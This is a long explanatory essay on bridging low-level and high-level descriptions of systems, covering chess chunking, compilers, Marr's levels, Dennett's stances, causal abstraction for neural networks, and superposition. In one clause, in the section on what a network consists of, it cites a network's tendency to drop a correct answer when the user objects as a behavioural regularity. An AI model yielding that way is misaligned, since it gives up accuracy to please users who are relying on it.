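# Bridging low-level and high-level descriptions of one system

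## Several true descriptions of one machine

A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a system, with its own units and rules for how those units change. Most complicated systems can be described at several levels. A computer adding up a bill is a circuit in which voltages rise and fall, a memory in which numbers replace other numbers, and a program that totals prices. A low-level description uses more and finer units than a high-level one. Bridging two levels means finding a rule that translates a description at one level into the matching description at the other. Programmers have had such rules for ordinary software since the 1950s. For neural networks, the trained systems behind present-day AI, researchers have only some of these rules, and searching for the rest is a large part of interpretability research.

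In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined a program that halts partway through. The computer might report that execution stopped at a particular memory address (printed as a string of ones and zeros), at a DIV instruction (the machine's command to divide), or during the evaluation of (A + B)/Z. All three reports are true descriptions of the same event. Someone who wrote the program in algebra can act on the third immediately by checking whether Z was zero, but would find the address nearly useless, even though it is just as accurate.

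In chapter X of the book, Hofstadter identified two problems that cases like this raise. One is how to build a system that takes a description at one level and produces the description at another. His example was a television screen, which can be described as a flat surface covered in flickering dots or as a picture of a laughing actress. Viewers see the actress in the dots without effort and without knowing how, and he considered connecting the two levels one of the major problems of AI research. The other problem is how to avoid confusion when descriptions of one system at different levels resemble each other, since people then switch between them without noticing.

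### Chunks on a chessboard

Hofstadter's evidence that people make such translations quickly came from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, to about the same depth, but remember positions better. After looking at a position from a real game for about five seconds, a master could put nearly every piece back in its place. This ability dropped off sharply below master level.

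In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a middle-game position of about 25 pieces and then rebuilt it on an empty board. On the first try, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. De Groot's masters had managed 23 or 24. Chase and Simon attributed the gap to their choice of positions, some of which came from the middle of an exchange; on quieter positions, their master's score rose from 62% to 81%. When they arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on positions from real games.

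A generally better memory would have helped masters on both kinds of board, so it cannot explain their advantage. The proposed explanation is chunking. Masters, like everyone else, can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but each of a master's items is a cluster of four or five pieces in a familiar relation, such as attacking or defending one another. Chase and Simon proposed that short-term memory holds only a label for each cluster, which gives access to the arrangement stored in long-term memory. The master therefore converts pieces into chunks while looking at the board, and chunks back into pieces while rebuilding it.

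Nobody can observe a chunk directly, so Chase and Simon needed a way to tell where one ends and the next begins. They filmed players copying a chess position that stayed in view. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after a single glance, so Chase and Simon treated any longer pause in the memory test as a boundary between chunks. A later re-test, *Expert Chess Memory*, found the two-second boundary robust, although its masters used substantially larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study.

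Chess masters recall random boards slightly better than novices do, although Hofstadter reported that they do no better. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected thirteen experiments that had used random boards, mostly as a control, and in twelve of them the strongest players beat the weakest. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, which had three subjects. Stronger players recall roughly one extra piece on random boards for every 400 points of Elo rating (the usual measure of chess strength), compared with about five on real positions. The advantage also seems to hold outside chess. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes a later analysis by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet of 45 studies with 1,401 participants, in which experts kept some advantage with random material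 from their own field, including musicians with shuffled notes and programmers with shuffled lines of code.

Gobet and Simon argue that masters have a small edge in remembering random boards because they pick up fragments, a few pieces that happen to form a familiar pattern. A computer model that had stored many such patterns showed the same effect. Large ideas alone, such as the name of an opening, would not help masters remember a random board. On this account, people get from single pieces to "White is pressing in the centre" through middle-sized units, and anyone who wants to retrace the steps has to find those units first. The units compress the boards that arise in play, where pieces are grouped in recurring ways, but they are nearly useless on other boards.

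### Compilers work downward

Computer programs have translated between levels of description for decades. The lowest level is machine language, in which each instruction is a pattern of bits. Some of the bits specify an operation, and others give the memory address it applies to. Assembly language replaces the bit patterns with short names such as DIV, roughly one for each operation. A program called an assembler looks up each name and writes out the bits. Because the correspondence is nearly one to one, translating the bits back into names is almost as easy.

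A compiler has more to do, because one line of its source language can stand for many machine steps. It might turn (A + B)/Z into four instructions that fetch the number at A's address, add the number at B's address, divide by the number at Z's address, and store the result. Addresses replace the names A, B and Z. Many compilers also reorder, merge and delete steps to make the program run faster. Different source texts can produce identical machine code, so the machine code alone does not determine which text it came from.

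A computer can report that it stopped at (A + B)/Z because the compiler, while translating the source into machine code, saved a table that pairs stretches of machine code with lines of the source. Getting from the machine code back to the source is then a matter of looking it up in the table. Without the table and the source, a reverse engineer can still reconstruct a good deal, but it helps to know that a person wrote the program in some known language and for some purpose.

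A trained network offers none of this help. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) stresses that today's networks start with virtually no information about their tasks and can do nothing useful until training has set their parameters. People do write source code for a network, but that code specifies the arithmetic and the training procedure. A compiler translates it in the ordinary way, and if the run crashes, the programmer will get a line number. The line will amount to something like "multiply this table of numbers by that one", whether the network was translating a poem or adding up a bill. The difference between those tasks lies in the numbers, which nobody wrote. So the translation has to go upward, from the numbers to a description that no one has on file and that may not exist in a tidy form.

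### Marr's levels and Dennett's stances

It would help to know what kind of high-level description to look for. Two schemes, one from vision science and one from philosophy, still supply much of the vocabulary.

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, the vision scientist David Marr (1982) explains his scheme with a supermarket cash register. The level of computational theory covers what the device does and why. The cash register adds, rather than multiplies, because of what shoppers and shops expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. According to Marr, these conditions together define addition, so the theory can state the operation and the reasons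 for it without describing how the machine works.

The level of representation and algorithm describes how the machine does its task. The designer picks a way of writing numbers and a procedure for working on them, such as Arabic numerals and the schoolroom method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals and 100101 in binary. Both forms contain the whole number, but a power of ten is easy to spot in Arabic numerals and a power of two is easy to spot in binary. Marr observes that any representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover. The same applies to networks, where a fact can be present in the numbers and still be very hard to read off them.

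The last level is hardware implementation, the physical system that carries out the procedure. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the till, but using a brain instead of transistors. Marr's more unusual example is a machine that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, to play noughts and crosses by a standard unbeatable method.

Marr held that the levels constrain each other only loosely, and his own research supports this. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain uses something close to the second algorithm, not the first. They did not have to change their theory of what the visual system computes, only their account of how it does so. Experiments could distinguish the algorithms because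 different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when they have too little information. The number of levels is less settled than the idea of levels. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) has four, including a separate one for the mechanisms between algorithm and hardware.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted descriptions by the predictions people make with them. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of nature to a thing's actual state. Taking the design stance means assuming that the thing will do what its maker designed it to do. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, a set of notes on Dennett, illustrates the difference with a clockwork clock. A physicist could work out from the state of the parts that the hands will show five o'clock in fifteen minutes, while everyone else can make the same prediction by knowing that it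 is a clock. The prediction from design fails if the mechanism breaks, but the physicist's does not. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and aims, and asking what such an agent would do next. The London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* notes that Dennett sometimes extended this stance even to a thermostat.

Dennett's recurring example was a chess-playing computer. Predicting its moves from the physical stance is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The design stance requires knowing the program, and Dennett thought the best machines of his day were beyond even their designers' understanding. A human opponent can better predict the computer's moves by asking what a strong player who wanted to win would do in its position.

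Philosophers disagree about whether the opponent's success in doing this would show that the machine has an aim somewhere inside it. Dennett's *True Believers* describes the rival views as they apply to people. A realist thinks that whether someone holds a belief is like whether she has a virus, a fact about what is inside her that observers guess at more or less well. An interpretationist thinks it is more like whether she has style, which depends partly on the observer's perspective. Dennett combines parts of both views. He imagines a Martian who predicts human affairs by physics alone and is astonished when an Earthling predicts correctly by attributing a few beliefs and desires to people. He argues that the Earthling is relying on a real pattern, which persists through physical variation that might as well be random, but that an observer who never takes the intentional stance will miss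 it.

Chess computers have since shown how little such a pattern can resemble the machinery that produces it. Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Davis recalled this forecast in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, when IBM's Deep Blue was playing the world champion Garry Kasparov, whom it went on to defeat in 1997. An opponent was wise to assume that Deep Blue would play a fork (a move that attacks two pieces at once) when it had the chance. But by Davis's account, the machine had no concept of forks or strategy and could not have said what checkmate is.

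An aim ascribed to a machine can predict every move it makes, whether or not any part of the machine works like an aim. Observing more moves often won't show whether such a part exists, and a researcher who looks inside needs a standard for judging whether a part matches the aim. The leading proposal is causal abstraction, which compares the effect of a change in the high-level description with the effect of the corresponding change inside the machine.

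### Levels of size and levels of function

The word "level" covers two different relations that are easy to confuse. The first is between a whole and the smaller parts that make it up, as in Marr's example of gas in a bottle, so the levels differ in size. Temperature and pressure are properties of an enormous number of particles, and nobody derives them by writing out one equation per particle. Physicists describe the gas in bulk, at its own level, and show that this description is consistent in principle with the description of the particles.

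The levels of description of the cash register differ in function, not size. The same event in the machine is a change of voltage under one description and the carrying of a one under another. Transistors are parts of the cash register, but they are not parts of addition. The rule for carrying a digit describes what an arrangement of transistors does, and a child can follow the same rule without transistors.

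Moving up in size and moving up in function often occur together, which is why people confuse them. A chunk on a chessboard is bigger than a piece, and it is also a unit of function because its pieces guard or threaten one another. But moving up in size is largely a matter of summing and averaging over the parts, while moving up in function requires a map, a rule for which low-level states count as which high-level value. The average voltage across a chip is a high-level quantity in the first sense, but it does not reveal that the chip is computing (A + B)/Z. Finding that expression requires knowing which differences in voltage count as different numbers and which make no difference. Without such a map, the claim that a machine is dividing by Z has no definite content.

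### What a neural network consists of

A neural network is a large calculation built out of small, similar steps. The small step is a neuron, which is a piece of arithmetic and resembles a nerve cell only loosely. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number of its own, its weight, adds up the products together with one more fixed number, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

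output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 4. Inputs of 2 and 3 give 1 − 3 + 4 = 2, so the output is 2. If the second input rises to 6, the sum falls to −1 and the output is 0. Increasing an input can raise the output if its weight is positive and lower it if its weight is negative.

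Neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron computes a result from the previous layer's numbers and passes it to the next layer. In a network that handles images, the first layer takes in the brightness and colour of each pixel. In a language model, the text is first split into words and pieces of words. The network then keeps a separate list of numbers for each position in the text, and further operations move information between positions. An activation is the list at one layer and one position while the network processes an input, and in large models it has thousands of entries. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, much like a program's text, while the activations are computed anew each time, like the contents of memory as the program runs.

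The weights get their values from training, and nobody decides what a given weight is for. In the textbook case, the engineer has a set of pictures, each labeled "cat" or "non-cat". The network's weights are useless at first. For each picture, the training program compares the network's output with the label and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the gap. Rothschild argues that this scheme, supervised learning, drives a far wider range of systems than the textbook case suggests, and that they differ mainly in where the corrections come from. For a language model, the corrections take almost no extra work to obtain, since any page of text already shows which word comes next.

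One way to describe a network is at the neuron level, by listing every weight and activation. This description is complete in the sense that anyone who has all of it can calculate the output exactly. There are lower levels, such as machine instructions and voltages, because the neurons are entries in a program that runs on chips. But engineers designed those levels and can explain them, and interpretability research mostly starts at the neurons and works up.

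At the feature level, the units are patterns in the activations that researchers propose each carry one meaning, such as "this text is in French". A feature is usually a direction, which is a fixed set of weights for combining the numbers in an activation into a single reading. If an activation had two entries, 3 and 4, and the weights were 0.6 and 0.8, the reading would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A gas can be described by grouping nearby particles, but grouping neighbouring neurons will not in general uncover features, because one feature can draw on many neurons and one neuron can contribute to many features. To find candidate features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few recurring patterns.

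A behavioural description covers what the network outputs in which situations. It includes plain regularities, such as a tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects, and the traits and aims that people ascribe to the network because of them. Dennett's intentional stance and the warning from Deep Blue both belong to this level.

These vocabularies correspond only roughly to Marr's levels. Features are closest to his level of representation, and an account of how one feature gives rise to another would be an algorithm in his sense. At the computational level, Marr asks what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. This question has no ready answer for a network that people designed for the task only by choosing examples. Rothschild thinks that a description in units, activations and weighted connections reveals relatively little about what such systems are doing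 as learners, and he works instead at the computational level. That is a sensible choice for a theory of learning, but explaining why a particular network gave a particular answer requires connecting the levels.

In 1979, no machine could recognize a picture from the dots on a screen, as Hofstadter's television viewer could. Trained networks now do this routinely. Given the pixel values of a photograph, a network will return "a woman laughing". In one sense that is the system he asked for, since it turns a low-level description into a high-level one. But engineers obtained it by training, without working out how the translation goes, so they have a file of weights and, for each photograph, a set of activations. Perhaps at some layer one pattern in those numbers represents a face and another an open mouth, or perhaps the network reaches its caption by a route nobody has words for yet. Its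 makers can print out every number involved and still not see what the numbers represent, like a viewer who can make out only the dots.

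## When a high-level description is true of the machine

A high-level description is useful when someone can reason with it without going back to the underlying numbers. We can therefore check whether it is true by comparing two routes: running the machine and then summarizing its final state, or summarizing its starting state and then running the high-level description from there. If the description is true, both routes give the same answer. Mathematicians say that two such routes commute, so this test is called the commuting criterion.

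### Four states, two groupings

Take a machine with four states that moves at random at every tick of a clock. The chances depend only on its current state:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| State 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| State 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| State 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose states 1 and 2 form group A, and states 3 and 4 form group B. The machine stays in A with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 from state 1 and 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 from state 2. It moves to A with probability 0.4 from either state 3 or state 4. Someone who knows only the current group can therefore predict the next group as well as someone who knows the exact state.

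The two routes also agree over longer runs. Suppose the machine starts in state 1 and takes two steps. Working through all four states gives final probabilities of 0.37, 0.24, 0.19 and 0.20, and the first two add up to a 0.61 chance of being in A. Working with the groups alone gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4, which is also 0.61.

Grouping states 1 and 3 together, and 2 and 4 together, doesn't work. The probability of staying in {1, 3} is 0.7 from state 1 but 0.5 from state 3, so the group alone doesn't determine it. Over a long observation, a machine in {1, 3} would stay there about 64% of the time. That figure is accurate, but it is an average that depends on how often the machine visits each state. If someone puts the machine into state 3, the probability of staying is 50%, not 64%.

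Both groupings discard the same amount of detail. In the one that works, states that are grouped together lead to the same group as each other, even though they lead to different individual states.

### From watching to intervening

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example of a variable that groups together things with different effects. Doctors used to treat total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some diet experiments found that raising it increased the risk, and others found that raising it lowered the risk. According to the medical consensus cited in the paper, one kind of cholesterol (LDL) is harmful and another (HDL) is protective. Raising total cholesterol was therefore not one intervention with one result, since two diets could raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects,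 depending on which kind they raised.

To rule out such cases, the commuting criterion has to cover interventions as well as undisturbed runs, which requires stating both descriptions as causal models. A causal model has variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the others. Values that come from outside the model make up the context. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules in place.

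Let L be the low-level model and H the high-level one. Write L(u, i) for the state that L reaches in context u under intervention i, and likewise for H. The map τ turns low-level states into high-level states, while υ and ω do the same for contexts and interventions. The criterion is then

τ(L(u, i)) = H(υ(u), ω(i))

for every context u and every intervention i that the researcher allows. The left side runs the machine and then summarizes, and the right side summarizes and then runs the high-level model. When the equation holds, with some conditions on the maps, H is a causal abstraction of L.

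Rubenstein and colleagues proposed the original version, which they call an exact transformation. It compares probabilities of outcomes instead of single outcomes, and it requires interventions to build on one another in the same way at both levels. If someone can remove one light bulb from a room and then a second, the high-level model has to allow the two corresponding steps. The researchers also worked out a case in which averages make good high-level variables. In this case, several causes feed into several effects, and their contributions add up. If a unit of each cause contributes the same total to the effects, the average of the causes determines the average of the effects, apart from outside influences. But when one cause contributes three times as much as another, the same rise in the average can have very different results, as with cholesterol.

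Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. If two unrelated models each allow only one context and no interventions, each has a single reachable state. Mapping every state of one model to the other's reachable state is then an exact transformation, in either direction. In another of their examples, the second of two switches copies the first in one model, while the switches are independent in the other. Suppose a researcher may set only the first switch in the copying model, and may only set both switches to the same value in the independent model. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, even though the first switch controls the second in only one of them.

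The trouble comes from being free to choose the maps and the interventions. Hilary Putnam and John Searle used that freedom to argue that almost any object can count as running almost any program. Beckers and Halpern's definition removes much of it. The equation has to hold in every context, the map has to reach every high-level state, and the map between states determines which interventions correspond. In their election example, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and the high-level variables are the groups' vote totals. Fixing all 33 votes in a group fixes its total, so it corresponds to a high-level intervention. Fixing one person's vote has no high-level counterpart, because the total can still vary.

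Their strictest version, constructive abstraction, sorts the low-level variables into separate clusters, one for each high-level variable, plus one for variables the high-level description ignores. It also requires a low-level counterpart for every high-level intervention. Some useful descriptions don't meet these requirements. For example, an object's kinetic and potential energy both depend on its mass, so their clusters would overlap. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, minor technical conditions aside, any description that supports every high-level intervention has the clustered form. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) offers examples that support every high-level intervention but don't have the clustered form.

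Separate clusters are also a poor fit for neural networks, in which one neuron can contribute to several features. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by allowing a change of coordinates before clustering. In one example, two neurons hold two binary inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. Rotating the pair back separates the inputs without losing anything, and the new coordinates can then be clustered.

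### A network small enough to check

Geiger and colleagues also describe a tiny network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Three neurons compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂, replacing any negative result with zero. The output is half their sum. For inputs of 7 and 3, the neurons hold 4, 0 and 10, so the output is half of 14, or 7.

An obvious high-level description is that the network compares the numbers and then picks the larger one. Geiger and colleagues reach it by dropping the third neuron as a separate variable, merging the other two into one variable, and merging that variable's values until they show only whether x₁ is larger. The resulting description gives the right output for every pair of positive numbers. Together, these three operations are enough to build any clustered map.

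Compare-and-pick correctly describes the network's outputs but not how the network produces them, so it is not a constructive abstraction of the network, although it has been presented as one. When the inputs are 3 and 7, the neurons hold 0, 4 and 10. Suppose we then change the first two neurons to 4 and 0, the values they would have if the inputs were 7 and 3. If the network used this comparison to choose a number, it would now choose the first input and return 3. Instead, it returns half of 4 + 0 + 10, which is still 7.

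A better description is that the network adds the sum of the two numbers to the gap between them and halves the result. The third neuron holds the sum, and the first two add up to the gap. Setting those two to 4 and 0 leaves the gap at 4, so the output should stay at 7, and it does. Setting them both to 1 makes the gap 2, and the description and the network both give 6.

The example shows how much a hypothesis about a network has to specify before anyone can test it:

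- the high-level variables, here the sum, the gap and the output;
- the values they can take, here numbers from zero upward;
- the dependencies, here that the inputs fix the sum and the gap, and these two alone fix the output;
- the map from neurons to variables, such as "add the first two neurons to get the gap";
- the range of inputs for which all this should hold.

"It returns the larger number" is true of this network for positive inputs but false in general. Given −2 and −5, the network returns 1.5, because the third neuron turns −7 into zero. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which restated constructive abstraction for networks, points out that one map per high-level variable determines the whole map, so writing it down takes less work than it might seem.

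A hypothesis is easier to satisfy and less informative when it leaves something unspecified. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) likewise notes that allowing fewer interventions weakens the connection between the two levels. Without any interventions inside the tiny network, compare-and-pick and sum-plus-gap would both have passed.

### Descriptions that are nearly true

Few descriptions of a large system commute exactly. The ideal gas law is inaccurate for every real gas, but engineers would be foolish to give it up. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, therefore measure how far apart the two routes end. They take the largest distance over all contexts and allowed interventions:

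max d( τ(L(u, i)), H(υ(u), ω(i)) )

If this error is at most α, then H approximates L to within α, and the match is exact when α = 0. By the same kind of measure, the bad grouping of the four-state machine still allows an approximate description. A rule that gives probability 0.6 for staying in {1, 3} and 0.4 for entering it from {2, 4} is never off by more than 0.1 on a single step.

Beckers and colleagues use El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific, as their running example. Chalupka and colleagues had started from wind speeds and sea temperatures on a grid of locations and searched for a few high-level states of each. They required that setting the high-level wind variable to a given state have the same effect on the high-level temperature variable, whichever of the many matching wind patterns was used to set it. One of the temperature states they found corresponded to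 what climate scientists call El Niño. The match between the levels was only approximate, which Beckers and colleagues consider normal in science.

Judging by the worst case can be too strict. In principle, someone could bring a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and describing the room by its temperature alone would fail badly. But real heaters have fans that spread the warmth. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define a version that weights each low-level intervention by how likely it is to have produced a given high-level change.

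Geiger and colleagues generalize this by leaving open how to score a mismatch, how to weight the interventions, and whether to report an average, a maximum or some other statistic. These choices can change whether a description counts as faithful, so readers need to know them to interpret a faithfulness score. For example, a description that is right on 999 of 1,000 inputs and badly wrong on the last has a low average error but a high maximum error. Geiger and colleagues also note that safety may require a perfectly faithful description for some kinds of input and a much less faithful one for others.

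Researchers can also give up coverage instead of accuracy. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* compares the options to reading one chapter of a book and reading a summary of the whole. A detailed account of one small circuit in a network is like the chapter, which gives every word of one part and leaves the rest open. An account of how large modules interact is like the summary, which loosely constrains the whole book. According to the essay, most interpretability research at the time was of the first kind. The two kinds can support each other, since a rough idea of what a module does makes its details much easier to work out.

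### Why some systems have good coarse descriptions

The commuting criterion checks a description that someone has already proposed. Rubenstein and colleagues give no rule for choosing among the descriptions that pass, and Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, complains that the theory is still more about equivalence between models than about abstraction proper. The criterion also does not guarantee that a given system has any good coarse description other than "inputs go in and outputs come out".

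The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave the best-known account of when to expect a high-level description to be true of a system. In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each subsystem interact strongly and the subsystems interact weakly. His example was a building whose rooms have thick walls, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room soon even out, while differences between rooms fade much more slowly. After a short time, one temperature per room is enough to predict how the building will cool or warm.

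Heat spreads faster within a room than between rooms, so two different arrangements of heat in one room become alike before their difference has much effect on the next room. Strong interactions inside each subsystem of a nearly decomposable system thus produce an approximate match in consequences without anyone arranging it, whereas states 1 and 2 of the four-state machine matched because somebody picked the numbers that way.

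Hofstadter illustrated Simon's idea in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* with a football team. People behave a little differently when they join a team, but they remain recognizable individuals, so the team can be described well in terms of its players. He contrasted this with the nucleus of an atom, where the forces between protons and neutrons are so strong that the particles barely survive in the form they have when free. Although textbooks call the nucleus a collection of protons and neutrons, treating them as separate objects that influence one another only slightly divides the nucleus into the wrong parts.

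Simon thought that near-decomposability would be common in nature, because complex things are more likely to survive interruptions as they form if they are built from stable smaller assemblies. In his parable, two watchmakers are often interrupted by telephone calls. One builds watches from finished sub-assemblies and loses little work at each call. The other's watch falls apart if he puts it down before it is complete, so he has to keep starting again.

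It is unclear how far this argument applies to neural networks. Training favors whatever reduces the error instead of joining finished parts, so the result may not divide neatly. Geiger and colleagues compare modern networks to the weather or an economy, with many densely connected small variables. A network could also be like the football team for some tasks and like the nucleus for others. But Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers, unlike meteorologists and economists, can read and change every small variable in a network exactly, so they can test any proposed division into parts.

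### Are high-level descriptions real?

Even when a description passes, philosophers disagree about whether its variables are real features of the machine or just a convenient way of talking about the numbers.

Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing it dot by dot, whether or not anyone has discovered that description. He illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four ticks. No cell moves, and gliders are not part of the rules. But someone who tracks gliders can predict much of what will happen on a large grid with very little calculation, though the prediction may be wrong when a glider hits something. Dennett held that beliefs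 are real in a similar sense.

Compression alone is a weaker requirement than causal abstraction. Compare-and-pick summarises the tiny network's outputs briefly and without error, so it captures a real pattern in the network's behaviour, but it makes wrong predictions about interventions inside the network. As with Deep Blue, a real pattern in a system's behaviour need not match anything in its mechanism.

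The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended high-level descriptions on different grounds. In "Special Sciences" (1974), he noted that people can pay for things with coins, cheques or strings of shells. Economists can state generalizations about payments, but payments have nothing interesting in common physically, so no law of physics will match an economic law term by term. Philosophers call it multiple realization when many different low-level arrangements can amount to the same high-level thing. Every payment is still a physical event, but Fodor concluded that economics has its own kinds and does not reduce to physics.

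Jaegwon Kim, a critic of this view, replied with the case of jade. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A geologist who has tested only jadeite has little reason to expect the same results from nephrite, so "jade" is a poor term for scientific laws. Kim asked why laws about a high-level kind that lumps together very different low-level states should be any more trustworthy than laws about jade.

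The four-state machine suggests when each of them is right. States 1 and 2 have different rows in the table, but they lead to groups A and B with the same probabilities, and laws about those groups are reliable. The group {1, 3} is like jade, since lessons from state 1 do not carry over to state 3. Low-level differences are a problem only when they affect what happens at the high level.

Kim also had a more general objection, the exclusion argument. He aimed it at the mind, but it applies equally to a program that crashes because Z is zero. Z's being zero consists of certain voltages, which are enough to cause the later voltages that make up the crash. Unless the crash had two separate and sufficient causes, Z's being zero seems to contribute nothing further. Kim concluded that a high-level property either is identical to a low-level property or has no effects of its own.

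Opponents objected that the argument would also rule out causes in biology and chemistry. Kim answered that it doesn't apply to levels of size, because a large object has powers that none of its parts have. A ten-kilogram table, for example, can dent a floor that none of its atoms could dent. The argument does apply to two descriptions of the same object that differ in function, such as the voltages and the value of Z, or a network's activations and the steps of an algorithm.

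James Woodward and other interventionists reply that X causes Y if an intervention that changed X would change Y. Setting Z to 5 prevents the crash, whichever voltages store the 5, but changing the voltages within the range that still counts as zero does not. The value of Z therefore makes the difference, and citing the exact voltages is misleading about what would have to change. Geiger and colleagues make the same point with an example from Stephen Yablo. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

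Michael Baumgartner objected to this reply that testing one cause normally requires holding the other causes fixed, and nobody can change Z while holding all the voltages fixed. Woodward answered that the rule does not apply when one variable consists of the others. For example, nobody can change total cholesterol while holding both kinds fixed, but this is no evidence about what cholesterol does. A follower of Kim can still object that the interventionist has explained which variables are good for controlling a crash, but not what produces it.

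However, interventionists do not accept every high-level variable as a cause. They accept Z because every way of setting it to zero leads to the crash, but they reject total cholesterol because the effect of raising it depends on which kind of cholesterol goes up.

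## Choosing the internal units to describe

Every map from a machine to a high-level description starts from a choice of low-level units, and a poor choice can mislead even someone with perfect measurements. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this on a microprocessor that engineers already understood at every level.

Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's early games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as a small brain and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours, and studied it with standard neuroscience methods.

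Removing parts is one of those methods. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games. A neuroscientist who found a brain cell that only one behaviour depends on might name the cell after that behaviour, and the same reasoning would label a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor".

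No transistor in the chip specializes in a game. Each belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two bits. Jonas and Kording doubt that a transistor's apparent specialty would carry over to other games. They suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, because starting a game uses many functions at once.

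Recordings from the transistors were also misleading. A few transistors switched on at a rate that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording plotted directly helps set that brightness. A search for patterns across all the transistors found real signals, including the chip's clock and the line that switches it between reading and writing memory. But these gave little insight into how the chip computes.

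Engineers explain the chip in terms of registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which contains adders. Each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Someone who knows these units can see that a damaged adder will produce wrong sums in any program that uses it. Nobody has such a list of parts for a trained neural network, so researchers have proposed several kinds of unit, including neurons, directions in the activations and pieces of the weights.

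### Neurons and superposition

Single neurons are the obvious units to start with, because the network computes each one separately. Some match a recognizable property. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues that found neurons that detect French text and others that detect program code. Removing one French neuron raised prediction error by 8% in a language model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. A neuron can therefore be a good detector of French even if the model barely depends on it.

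Many other neurons respond to several unrelated features. Sometimes a rotation is enough to separate these features, as with the pair of neurons in Geiger and colleagues' example. But a layer can also represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. In that case, no rotation can give every feature its own neuron.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. We can read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and replacing any negative result with zero.

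| Active features, each at strength 2 | Activation | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it interferes with the readings for the other two, but this interference is negative and the last step removes it. When two features are active, interference halves both readings. When all three are active, they cancel out, and no method of reading can distinguish the result from an activation with no features.

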